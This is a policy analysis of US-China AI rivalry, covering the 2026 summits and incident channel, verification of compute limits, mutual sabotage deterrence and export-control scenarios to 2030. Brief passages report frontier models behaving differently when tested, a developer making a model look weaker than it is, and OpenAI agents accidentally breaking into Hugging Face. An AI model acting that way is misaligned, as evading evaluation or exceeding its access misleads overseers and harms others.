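Each superpower could count the other's launchers because satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines under construction. The ABM Treaty banned interference with this surveillance. AI models would be harder to count, because a model's weights fit on a few storage devices and a developer can copy them in hours. Inspectors who counted models would also learn little about what the models can do. Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often wrong.

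Missiles and AI models also differ in who owns them. The American government owned its missiles and could stop buying them. Companies own the frontier models and earn money from them, so an American promise to slow down would need a law or contracts that bind those companies. Beijing has more power over its developers, but Washington might doubt that Beijing would use this power against firms it wants to succeed. An AI freeze would also cost investors a great deal, whereas a missile freeze saved money for both governments that agreed to it.

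Parity may also be less stable in AI than it was in nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, each superpower could destroy the other even if it had several hundred fewer missiles, so a modest lead was worth little. If AI research compounds, a lead of a few months could become decisive, and neither country could safely ignore a small violation of an agreement.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

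Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Lawder reported that in May the two sides were planning a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Talks planned for September would be the first AI dialogue between the two countries under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Officials discussed AI during trade consultations just before Xi's state visit, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive".

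The September summit produced the year's clearest commitments on AI, because both governments published them in nearly the same words. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), has the same two items but refers to "SI", for super intelligence. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's claim that both countries had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

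Neither text defines an incident. In November, Bessent said the channel should carry prompt warnings about serious incidents. He also said the dialogue would cover human oversight and how to assess advanced models before deployment, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported. As of November 17, the talks were still due, and officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

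The Shenzhen meeting on November 19 lasted about an hour. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against the safety risks of AI and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

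The agreement on military AI became public a day later, when Bessent described it on television. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying the leaders agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". These rules differ, since a drone that chose its own target would break the first but perhaps not the second. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention the agreement, and neither side has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

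| Subject | Status in early December 2026 | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments announced it in writing | Whether it will lead to any limits |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments announced it in writing | Which incidents count, who staffs it, what follows an alert |
| Military crisis communication | China listed a promise to conclude a memorandum "as soon as possible" | The memorandum's contents |
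| Humans in military decisions | An American official described an agreement | Which decisions it covers and how anyone would check |
| AI under human control | Xi called for it | What either country would have to do |
| Global AI rules | Trump rejected them | Whether narrower joint rules are acceptable to him |

Trump's position on cooperation was unclear. A week after the September summit, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Competition also continued during the diplomacy. The new American rule on remote access took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and the dispute over chips was still unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). In September, Xi had told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against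 each other", which was probably a complaint about export controls (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump*, 2026).

It is unclear from the talks so far whether a lead or parity is better for negotiations. China and the United States discussed guardrails in May, when CAISI estimated that China was eight months behind. They kept talking after Kimi K3 seemed to close the gap in July and after American models pulled ahead in the autumn. But none of their commitments required either country to develop AI more slowly. The commitments are more like the 1963 hotline than the SALT arms limits, and governments can agree to measures of that kind almost regardless of the size of the gap.

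The incident channel could still be valuable. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face by accident. If they had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing might have mistaken the accident for an American attack, and a quick warning could have prevented retaliation. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, argues for building a habit of talking before an emergency. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the summit's working-level contacts as an effort to make stability less dependent on the two leaders (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

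### What inspectors would have to check

A joint slowdown would require much more of both countries, and each would want proof that the other was complying. Inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips each country has, where they are, and what they are computing.

New chips are the easiest to check because only a few factories make advanced AI chips and high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could count the output and follow it to data centers. Chips already in use are harder to account for. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggling into China differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, so inspectors who accepted the low figure could miss enough chips for several large training runs.

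Satellites can find the largest data centers by their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. At about two kilowatts per chip, 100,000 chips need 200 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But 5,000 chips need only 10 megawatts, and their building could look like an ordinary commercial data center. A developer could spread a secret training run over 20 such sites. Slow connections between them would waste some computing power but would not necessarily prevent the run.

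Even a complete list of data centers would not show whether a company was training a new model or serving customers. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips occasionally save a record of the weights they are working on. The developer would later give a training history to inspectors, who would check that it reproduces the saved weights.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1%, for a banned run. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, the chance that at least one was used in the run is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If checking such a chip reveals the violation only 10% of the time, the chance of catching it falls to 26%. The sample would also miss any chips the country never declared, so inspectors need both reliable counts and reliable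 records.

Several things remain very hard to check:

- Today's data centers do not have a tamper-proof system of this kind that both governments trust.
- Reinforcement learning generates huge numbers of answers, so much of the work looks like serving customers.
- Researchers can improve algorithms through small experiments that fall below any practical threshold.
- Inspectors might learn trade secrets, and each government would suspect the other of using inspections to spy.

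Better algorithms would not undermine a limit on what models can do, but inspectors would have to test unreleased models. Rendall and colleagues note that frontier models can often distinguish tests from real use and sometimes behave differently during tests. A developer could also deliberately make a model look weaker than it is.

The two governments could therefore verify a halt to very large new data centers much sooner than a halt to AI progress. That might be enough for a modest agreement because, as in Gan's model, inspectors can deter cheating without catching every violation. However, parity would leave them less time to detect cheating.

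### The temptation to act first

A country that expects to fall behind permanently may prefer a confrontation now to weakness later. Suppose China has a 50% chance of winning and expects this to drop to 10% once American models start improving themselves. Sabotage that kept the chance at 50% would be worth to China up to 40% of the value of winning. American leaders would have the same incentive if a Chinese developer was about to pull far ahead. The leading country could promise not to exploit its advantage, but the promise would be hard to believe because nobody could enforce it afterwards.

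Rendall and colleagues note that states have started preventive wars out of this kind of fear, but give reasons to doubt that AI would cause one. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's program, and bombing its data centers would mean attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. Fearon also thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from superintelligent AI. A country that lost the race could then still deter an invasion, so it would have less reason to start a preventive war.

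These reasons would weaken if one country's models were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. Rendall and colleagues compare this situation to the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States risked nuclear war. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already a possible cause of war.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using the threat of such attacks to keep the peace. Its plan is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and the expectation of sabotage would discourage states from trying.

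A state could respond first with espionage and covert cyberattacks that spoil a rival's training runs. If those failed, it could attack the power supply and finally the data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to explain these steps to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. They also recommend building data centers far from cities. They think this deterrence already exists in a basic form because large data centers are vulnerable.

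Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney responded in 2025 with the essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examined what the mutual sabotage proposal would have to change to meet the usual conditions for deterrence. The rival has to notice the project in time, be able to stop it, and be willing to accept the consequences. If the chances of these were 60%, 50% and 50%, a state bidding for dominance would face only a 15% risk of being stopped. A nuclear attack, by contrast, is unmistakable, and the victim's surviving missiles can still destroy the attacker.

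The trigger for sabotage is also unclear. Developers already use AI to help build new models, and the shift toward full automation is gradual. A state that acted early would be attacking ordinary commercial research, but if it waited for clear evidence of runaway progress, the rival might already have copied the model to other sites.

Parity would make sabotage more tempting. Delaying a rival by three months does little for a country that is 12 months behind, but it gives a country that is level a three-month lead. Each government would have more reason to suspect the other of hacking, and to blame it when a training run failed by accident.

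Deterrence and arms control both depend on knowing what the other country is building. A government that cannot see a rival's training runs cannot credibly threaten them or verify a promise to stop them. But a list of data centers that reassures a treaty partner could also be used to choose targets. During SALT, missile silos and submarines gave each superpower some protection against a surprise attack even after the other had counted its launchers. Data centers are much less protected, so governments may be reluctant to reveal as much about them as a strict agreement would require.

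## How parity would change the case for export controls

If Chinese AI caught up with American AI, some people would conclude that export controls had failed, and others that they had been too loose. Either could be right, depending on how China caught up. A ban on selling chips does little to stop China from developing better algorithms or making its own chips.

The answer also depends on what the controls are for. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the controls are about advanced AI rather than semiconductors as such, because the largest training runs may need millions of chips by 2030. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* reports a common complaint that nobody has clearly defined or measured the security gains. A Chinese model as good as the best American one would mean the controls had failed if their aim was to keep the United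 States ahead in models, but not if it was to limit how many copies of such a model China can run.

China would probably combine several routes to parity, but the policy consequences are easier to see one route at a time:

| How China reached parity | Controls that would still work | Controls that would do little | Possible replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chips, whether bought, smuggled or rented | Limits on chip sales and rentals, equipment and memory controls | Few, if Washington enforced them | Supervised rental from American cloud companies |
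| Better algorithms and distillation | Chip controls, as a limit on how much AI China can run | Chip controls, as a way to keep Chinese models behind | Limits on access to American models and on the use of Chinese ones |
| China's own chips | Controls on machines and parts, if Chinese factories still needed them | Bans on chip sales | Competition for foreign customers, agreements with Beijing |

### Parity through American chips and rented compute

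To match American cloud companies, China would need about 13 million more H100-equivalents, over half of what Nvidia will make in 2026. China could not buy that many legally under the January 2026 rule, which caps sales of each chip to China at half of American sales. Parity by this route would mean that Washington had dropped the cap, allowed rentals on a huge scale or lost control of smuggling.

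Washington could reverse much of this. Suppose each country has 100 units of compute, and China has bought 40 of its units and rents the other 60 abroad. If Washington ended the rentals, China would have 40 units left. If Washington also stopped new sales and American compute doubled over the next year, the United States would have five times as much compute as China.

Chips sold to China would stay there, which is one reason to prefer renting to selling. A cloud provider can check who its customers are, look for signs of a large training run and end the contract. Controls on equipment and memory would also remain valuable, because they would keep China from replacing American chips with its own.

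This kind of parity therefore strengthens the case for controls but also makes them more dangerous to use, because a sudden loss of compute could tempt Beijing to act before it fell too far behind.

Enforcement would have to improve a great deal. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that Nvidia told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. A large provider could meet that condition and still rent tens of thousands of chips to Chinese developers, far more than the November rule on remote access allows without a license.

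Nvidia has also developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), the company plans to cover more than 100,000 chips at foreign rental companies. Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025 was more than six times that.

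### Parity through better algorithms and distillation

If Chinese developers matched American models with a sixth of the compute, chip controls would have failed to keep Chinese models behind. But the United States could still run about six times as many copies of an equally good model.

Under parity, the usefulness of chip controls would depend on the danger they are meant to prevent. Kimi K3 runs on as few as 64 chips, so the controls could hardly stop a government from using a similar model to look for software flaws. They would still limit China's ability to run millions of AI researchers or put AI agents into every industry, because those uses take far more compute.

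Chip controls can still matter when AI becomes more efficient, because efficiency makes each chip more useful. DeepSeek's R1 started an argument about this, and Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (February 2025) describes the opposing view, that DeepSeek's efficiency had disproved a core assumption of the controls, that competing at the frontier takes huge numbers of the best chips. But if a new method lets one chip do the work of three, keeping 100,000 chips out of China has the same effect as keeping out 300,000 did before. The controls would become pointless only if Chinese developers had enough chips for everything they wanted to do.

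Controls also make this route harder, because a developer with less compute needs a bigger advantage in algorithms to draw level.

If distillation had closed the gap, the obvious response would be to limit access to American models. Chhabra told senators that Chinese labs use distillation to "compensate for their deficit in compute", and on this view an unprotected model is another loophole in the chip controls. American companies could check customers' identities more strictly and hide more of their models' reasoning, and BIS could put companies that distill without permission on the Entity List. These measures would inconvenience honest customers and could not take back answers that Chinese developers had already collected. They would probably reopen the gap gradually, as American companies released new models that Chinese developers could not copy.

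If Chinese researchers had instead found better algorithms themselves, American companies would have something to learn from them, and limits on access to American models would achieve little.

Washington could also restrict Chinese models in the United States, for example by barring federal agencies and their contractors from using them. This could protect users from censorship and hidden flaws, and deprive Chinese developers of some revenue. It would not make the models less capable or stop an attacker from downloading published weights, and it would hurt American companies that build products on Chinese models.

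### Parity through China's own chips

Export controls would have the least effect if Chinese chips were as good and as plentiful as American ones. A ban on Nvidia sales would then reduce Nvidia's revenue but barely reduce China's supply of compute.

This is also the slowest route, and the mid-2030s is a plausible early date. According to Hudson Institute testimony, Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and the gap could reach 17 times by 2027.

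Controls on chipmaking machines and memory are most useful well before parity. In Tao (2026), *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, the Chinese telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang names the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck. Once Chinese companies could build these machines, the United States and its allies would have little left to withhold. If Chinese factories still relied on Dutch and Japanese machines, the Dutch and Japanese governments could refuse to supply parts and repairs, which would hurt the factories more as the machines aged.

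The United States would also find it harder to count China's chips, because counting those made in Chinese factories would require Beijing's cooperation. An inspection agreement might have to replace controls that once worked without China's consent.

### Two scenarios for 2030

In December 2026, Rhodium Group estimated how much American policy could change the lead in compute by 2030. It compared the compute installed in the United States with the compute available to Chinese companies at home and abroad.

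In the transactional scenario, President Trump makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese developers rent compute from the big American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, the administration and Congress enforce the controls against smuggling and remote access and withdraw the licenses for H200s. The outcome in 2030 also depends on how quickly China expands its own chip production.

The earlier formula converts these leads into a lag of 12·ln(R)/ln(g) months, where R is the American lead in compute and g is the yearly growth in effective compute at the frontier. The months below are illustrative and are not part of Rhodium Group's forecast.

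| Scenario | American lead in compute | Lag if g = 10 | Lag if g is between 20 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional, 2027 | 7 times | 10.1 months | 7.8 to 14.5 |
| Transactional, 2030, weak Chinese production | 5 times | 8.4 months | 6.4 to 12.0 |
| Transactional, 2030, strong Chinese production | 3 times | 5.7 months | 4.4 to 8.2 |
| Strict, 2027 | 12 times, up from 6 | 13.0 months, up from 9.3 | 10.0 to 18.5 |
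| Strict, 2030, weak Chinese production | 17 times | 14.8 months | 11.3 to 21.1 |
| Strict, 2030, strong Chinese production | 5 times | 8.4 months | 6.4 to 12.0 |

None of these outcomes is parity in compute. Even with loose controls and strong Chinese production, the United States has three times as much.

Strict enforcement lengthens the lag much more if Chinese production is weak. With g = 10, it adds about six months to the lag in 2030 if production is weak, and less than three if production is strong. Under strict enforcement, the lag is also about six months longer with weak production than with strong production. Controls on equipment and memory, which affect production, could therefore matter as much by 2030 as controls on the chips themselves.

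The formula leaves out copying. Suppose distillation and other borrowed methods let Chinese developers do three times as much with each chip, while American developers gained nothing. Under the formula, a threefold American lead would then disappear, although Chinese developers would still need a few months to train each copy. A 17-fold lead would still mean a lag of nine months. Together, loose chip controls and weak protection against distillation could bring about parity in models, which neither would do alone.

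Rhodium Group thinks an inconsistent policy between the two scenarios is more likely than either one. Fear of Chinese retaliation and changes in who has influence at the White House would keep Washington from committing to either policy, while Beijing continued to pursue self-reliance. Both scenarios also require the United States to prevent smuggling and unregulated rentals. A transactional policy makes little sense if Chinese companies can get the same compute without a deal.

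### Slowing China so that the United States can slow down

Amodei argues in his September essay on pacing that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead (Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). With a nine-month lead, American companies could slow down by up to nine months. At parity, they could not slow down at all unless China did too.

Export controls matter to the argument because they widen the US lead. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quotes the essay's request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China".

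Amodei does not think parity would be stable either. In a January 2025 essay quoted in *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025), he argued that even if the two countries had equal AI systems, China could direct more talent and money to military uses. This, combined with its industrial base, might give China a commanding lead.

Export controls alone cannot provide the time Amodei wants. He believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, but in the illustration above, strict enforcement adds three to six months by 2030. The rest would have to come from the existing lead or from an agreement with China. The extra months would improve safety only if American companies used them for safety work, and so far the largest voluntary delay has been Anthropic's six weeks.

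Amodei's limit may be too strict if Chinese developers depend heavily on copying American work, since an American pause would then slow them too. A pause would not slow them in this way if they had reached parity through their own algorithms.

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but questions how much a lead in models would achieve. A country with a better model still has to find minerals, run factories, build drones and train soldiers. Amodei's own point about China's industrial base also suggests that a lead in models might not make up for China's advantage in industry.

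Chinese critics see a contradiction in asking for both cooperation and containment. Xiang told the Global Times that Amodei accepts the need to work with China on pacing while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, which gives it a commercial reason to want controls. That is a good reason to check Anthropic's numbers, but it does not make the argument for controls wrong.

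*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will never accept a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to throttle trade to bring about a deal that binds both countries. Amodei's plan, by contrast, keeps the export controls in place during any coordination. If Beijing expects the controls to stay whether or not it signs a deal, the controls give it no reason to sign.

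Threats to restrict chip exports work best while China depends on American chips. They would give the United States a lot of leverage if China had reached parity by renting American compute, but almost none if it had used its own chips.

### Huang's case for selling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks tight controls sacrifice American influence. He told the Senate Banking Committee that the United States is best served when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He also said America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country.

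Two days earlier, Huang had told House investigators that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market in which to expand. EconoTimes reports that he compared this to 5G mobile networks, where Huawei became a leading equipment supplier, and said, "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G".

Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument. Huang valued China's AI market at $50 billion in May 2025, but H200 shipments to Chinese customers made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter ending in July 2026.

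Huang's argument has a weak point for now, because Huawei already sells all the AI chips it can make. More Nvidia sales would add to China's compute without taking many customers from Huawei. Once Huawei had chips to spare, competition from Nvidia would matter more and might reduce the revenue Huawei needs to develop better chips. The argument is therefore strongest when Chinese production is growing quickly but Chinese chips are still worse than Nvidia's.

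China's dependence on American chips gives Washington leverage only if it is willing to stop the sales, so a government that sold chips to gain influence would still need a credible threat of export controls.

Congress has little sympathy for the case for selling chips to China. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, saying of chips going to China that "that door must be slammed shut". The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of putting profit before national security. Scott also insisted that the AI race would have a winner. Lawmakers who think this way might respond to parity by tightening every control, including those that no longer have much effect.

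### Beijing's limits on Nvidia chips

China's government has not let its companies become as dependent on Nvidia as Huang would like. By May 2026, the United States had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing also controls imports.

In July, China prepared to allow limited chip purchases. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while China stayed focused on self-sufficiency. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company's American license was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland.

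AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by November. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. The stored chips would provide about two thirds as much computing power as all the chips Huawei will make in 2026, so Beijing was giving up a lot by withholding approval.

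Chinese officials wanted companies to use H200s for training and Chinese chips for inference where possible. This division suits Beijing because American chips help with the work that Chinese chips do worst, while Chinese suppliers keep the larger and more lasting market. Huang hopes that selling the chips will achieve almost the opposite.

Chinese companies still want American hardware. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list price. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than six million yuan (about $850,000) in mainland China, three times its price a year earlier. American and Chinese limits both contributed to the shortage behind that price, so it can't be used to judge how well the American controls work on their own.

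Nvidia then stopped selling AI chips to China despite American approval, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported on November 18. The analyst Ma Jihua told Tao that a long halt could speed up the move to domestic chips. If so, Nvidia's withdrawal, Beijing's policy and the American rules would all be pushing China toward self-reliance.

### Whether the controls spurred Chinese innovation

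Huang's other claim, that controls speed up China's progress, can be partly tested, and the best evidence concerns software. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) examines policy documents, model releases, scientific papers, patents and activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

One measure is the number of forks, the copies that developers make of a project so they can change it. Around major American policy events, the average Chinese project related to language models gained 0.143 more forks a week, or about one extra fork every seven weeks. The average American project gained 0.012 more a week, or about one every 83 weeks. The difference was largest around export controls that directly restricted access to computing power.

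After the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted toward methods that save compute, such as compressing models and running them on small devices. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes Chinese developers' focus on efficiency partly to the controls and partly to weaker domestic chips and less capital.

Jin and colleagues describe an association and do not claim that it is causal. Both countries had policies favouring open-source AI before the chip controls tightened, and developers may have copied more code for other reasons at about the same time. Forking code also takes only a click, so it is weak evidence of invention.

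Even if the controls caused the shift, they helped China only if it gained more from better algorithms than it lost in chips. In Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030, strict enforcement leaves Chinese companies with roughly 30% to 60% of the compute they would have under a transactional policy, assuming the same American compute in both. To come out ahead, they would need the shortage to make their algorithms 1.7 to 3.4 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. American developers would also have to gain less from the new methods than Chinese companies do, even though Chinese companies publish many of them. Jin and colleagues measured interest in efficiency, so their study cannot show whether any gain was that large.

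The evidence on chips is similar. Jin and colleagues note that China's Five-Year Plans have prioritized technological self-reliance since the 2016–2020 plan, well before the 2022 controls. The controls gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to pursue that goal. Open-weight models also help them pursue it. Tao reports that an open-source project now supports DeepSeek V4 Pro on several Huawei systems.

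The controls probably sped up parts of Chinese innovation, but there is little evidence that they brought China closer to parity. Even Xiang, speaking to a state newspaper, said the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time".

### Whether controls feed the race

Other critics worry more about how the controls affect relations between the two countries than about whether they work. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, from mid-2025, argues that the controls turned AI into a contest only one country can win and blocked international work on safety. The essay recalls that Amodei himself warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen".

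Washington and Beijing agreed to the AI dialogue and incident channel of 2026 while the controls were in force, which weakens part of this criticism. But neither country agreed to slow down, and the dispute over chips may be one reason.

The fear of falling behind could also cause a conflict. Bauschard cites a March 2025 warning by FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt American projects before the advantage became permanent. A bigger lead gives the United States more time to work on safety, but it could also make China think this is its last chance to act.

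The risk of a war over Taiwan depends partly on how China reaches parity. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so if China depended on those chips, starting a war there would damage its own AI industry. If China made its own chips instead, a war would mainly cut off the American supply. Export controls that pushed China to make its own chips could therefore remove one of its reasons not to attack, though it would have many others.

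Parity also changes the balance between a control's benefits and the hostility it causes. A ban that delays China by six months may be worth some resentment. If China had equally good chips of its own, the same ban would cause resentment without adding to the US lead. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, such a ban could only make the race more dangerous.

### Minerals as a countermeasure

China's most effective answer to the chip controls is its hold on raw materials. Goujon and colleagues rate it as dominant in critical minerals.

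In 2024 China generally banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in semiconductors and weapons. It restricted some rare earths, another group of metals, in April 2025. That October it widened those controls and extended them to certain industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

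After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended the October measures and the general ban on the three metals for a year. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that a ban on exports to American military users stayed in place.

In the same truce, the United States suspended a rule that would have extended export controls to companies affiliated with those already on its lists. The threat seems to have persuaded Washington to give up at least one export control, for a time, to keep receiving the minerals. Both sides extended their suspensions in November 2026, as Ma (2026) reports in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*.

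A week later, the new American rule on remote access tested the truce. China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and the commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). But on November 24 the same ministry extended the suspension of the metals ban for another two months.

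The pause on the wider rare-earth controls now ends on January 10, 2027, and the pause on the metals ban ends on January 27. BIS stops taking comments on the remote access rule on January 19, so Beijing can use both deadlines to press for changes to the rule.

China has more reason to avoid restricting mineral exports while it depends on American chips, because Washington could retaliate by cutting off more compute. If China had its own chips, it could restrict minerals at less risk, and the United States would have one less concession to offer in exchange for them. China's leverage would shrink if other countries built their own mines and refineries. The Cairo Review essay expects Western countries to need these in the long run.
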